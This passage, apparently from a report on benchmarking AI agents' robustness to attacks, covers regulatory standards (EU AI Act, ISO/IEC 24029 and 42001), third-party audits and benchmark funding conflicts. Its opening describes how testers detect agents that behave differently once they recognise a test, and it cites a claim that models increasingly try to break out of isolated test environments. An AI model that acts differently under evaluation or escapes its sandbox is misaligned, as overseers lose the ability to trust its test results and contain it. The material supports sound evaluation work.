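Testers can check whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test by running the same attacks in two settings, one with obvious signs of a test (such as invented company names and an empty inbox) and one that closely imitates real work. If an agent leaks more data in the realistic setting, it may have recognised the artificial one as a test. The difference could also arise because the realistic inbox is harder to work with, so testers should compare the agents' performance on ordinary tasks in both settings. They can also check logs from real use, although successful attacks there may be rare or go unnoticed.

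A test that connects agents to real systems is harder to recognise as a test, but a mistake in it can cause real damage. Slater told Axios that models are getting better at trying to break out of isolated test environments.

### What laws and technical standards require

No law or standard in the table below prescribes one robustness score for comparing systems.

| Document | What it covers | Does it set a comparable measure? |
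|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | No, it requires an "appropriate" level |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | No, it requires standardised protocols but doesn't specify them |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) | Overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Use of formal methods to prove robustness properties | Only for proofs of the same property over the same inputs |
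| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages AI | No, it covers the organisation's processes |
| NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy (2025) | Terms for attacks and defences | No, and its use is voluntary |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment, which overlaps with robustness to new data. It also requires protection against attacks such as adversarial examples and tampering with training data. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, but two vendors could both comply by reporting results from different tests.

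Article 15 partly provides for this problem by requiring the European Commission to work with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Buyers will have to wait for the duties themselves to apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

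The second part of ISO/IEC 24029 comes closest to providing a measure that can be compared across systems. It concerns proofs like those behind certified robustness, where two results are comparable if they cover the same images and the same permitted changes. However, the standard doesn't specify one set of images and changes for all users, and such proofs are hard to obtain for large language models.

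MLCommons says its jailbreak benchmark supports ISO/IEC 42001 by producing test records and a figure to use in risk assessments. A company could follow a sound process like this and still have a vulnerable model.

Requirements for outside evaluation are also growing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 55. It asks developers whose models pose systemic risks to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) proposes a way to gather evidence under the code and reports the results as a "Systemic Risk Index". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices.

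An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it described. But if two companies chose different attacks, favourable audits of both can't show which model is safer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to compare such safeguards across models.

The US government has been developing tests of leading AI models whose results may never be public. Axios reported that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to establish a classified process for benchmarking these models. Secrecy makes sense for tests of dangerous cyber abilities, but buyers can't compare models using results that stay classified.

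### Who pays and who gets access

MLCommons is a US non-profit business association (a 501(c)(6) organisation) and relies partly on sponsors. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations in its working group, alongside universities and research institutes. These companies know a great deal about attacks and defences, but they have an interest in how their own models score.

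Other benchmarks have similar ties to developers. Axios describes Irregular, which published a new cyber benchmark in 2026, as working closely with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic is developing a jailbreak benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, which would measure both whether a jailbreak is possible and what its consequences are. Severity is worth measuring, but a developer in the group could benefit from a definition of "serious" that excludes its own model's weaknesses.

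Such ties don't make a result wrong. Even without any dishonesty, however, a developer that helps to choose the attacks can learn what to defend against before its rivals do. An operator can reduce the risk in several ways:

- disclose its funders, including any developers whose systems it tests;
- keep developers' employees away from sealed items and scoring;
- give every developer the same notice, practice material and chance to correct mistakes;
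- commit to publishing every result before testing begins.

Testers also need access to the agents, and a vendor that controls access can refuse a test, block the tester's account or provide a specially prepared version. Buying an ordinary customer account without announcing the test avoids some of this, but it gives testers little information about filters or logs. Deeper access lets testers find failures they would otherwise miss, but it increases the vendor's security risk. If testers get deeper access to only one of two agents, they should publish the extra findings separately from the comparison.

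The fifty housing associations could fund their benchmark through annual fees, so that no vendor could withdraw its money after a bad result. Some conflicts of interest would remain, because an association that has already bought agent A may not want its tenants to read about the agent's failures. The associations should therefore agree on the publication rules before any of them sees a score.
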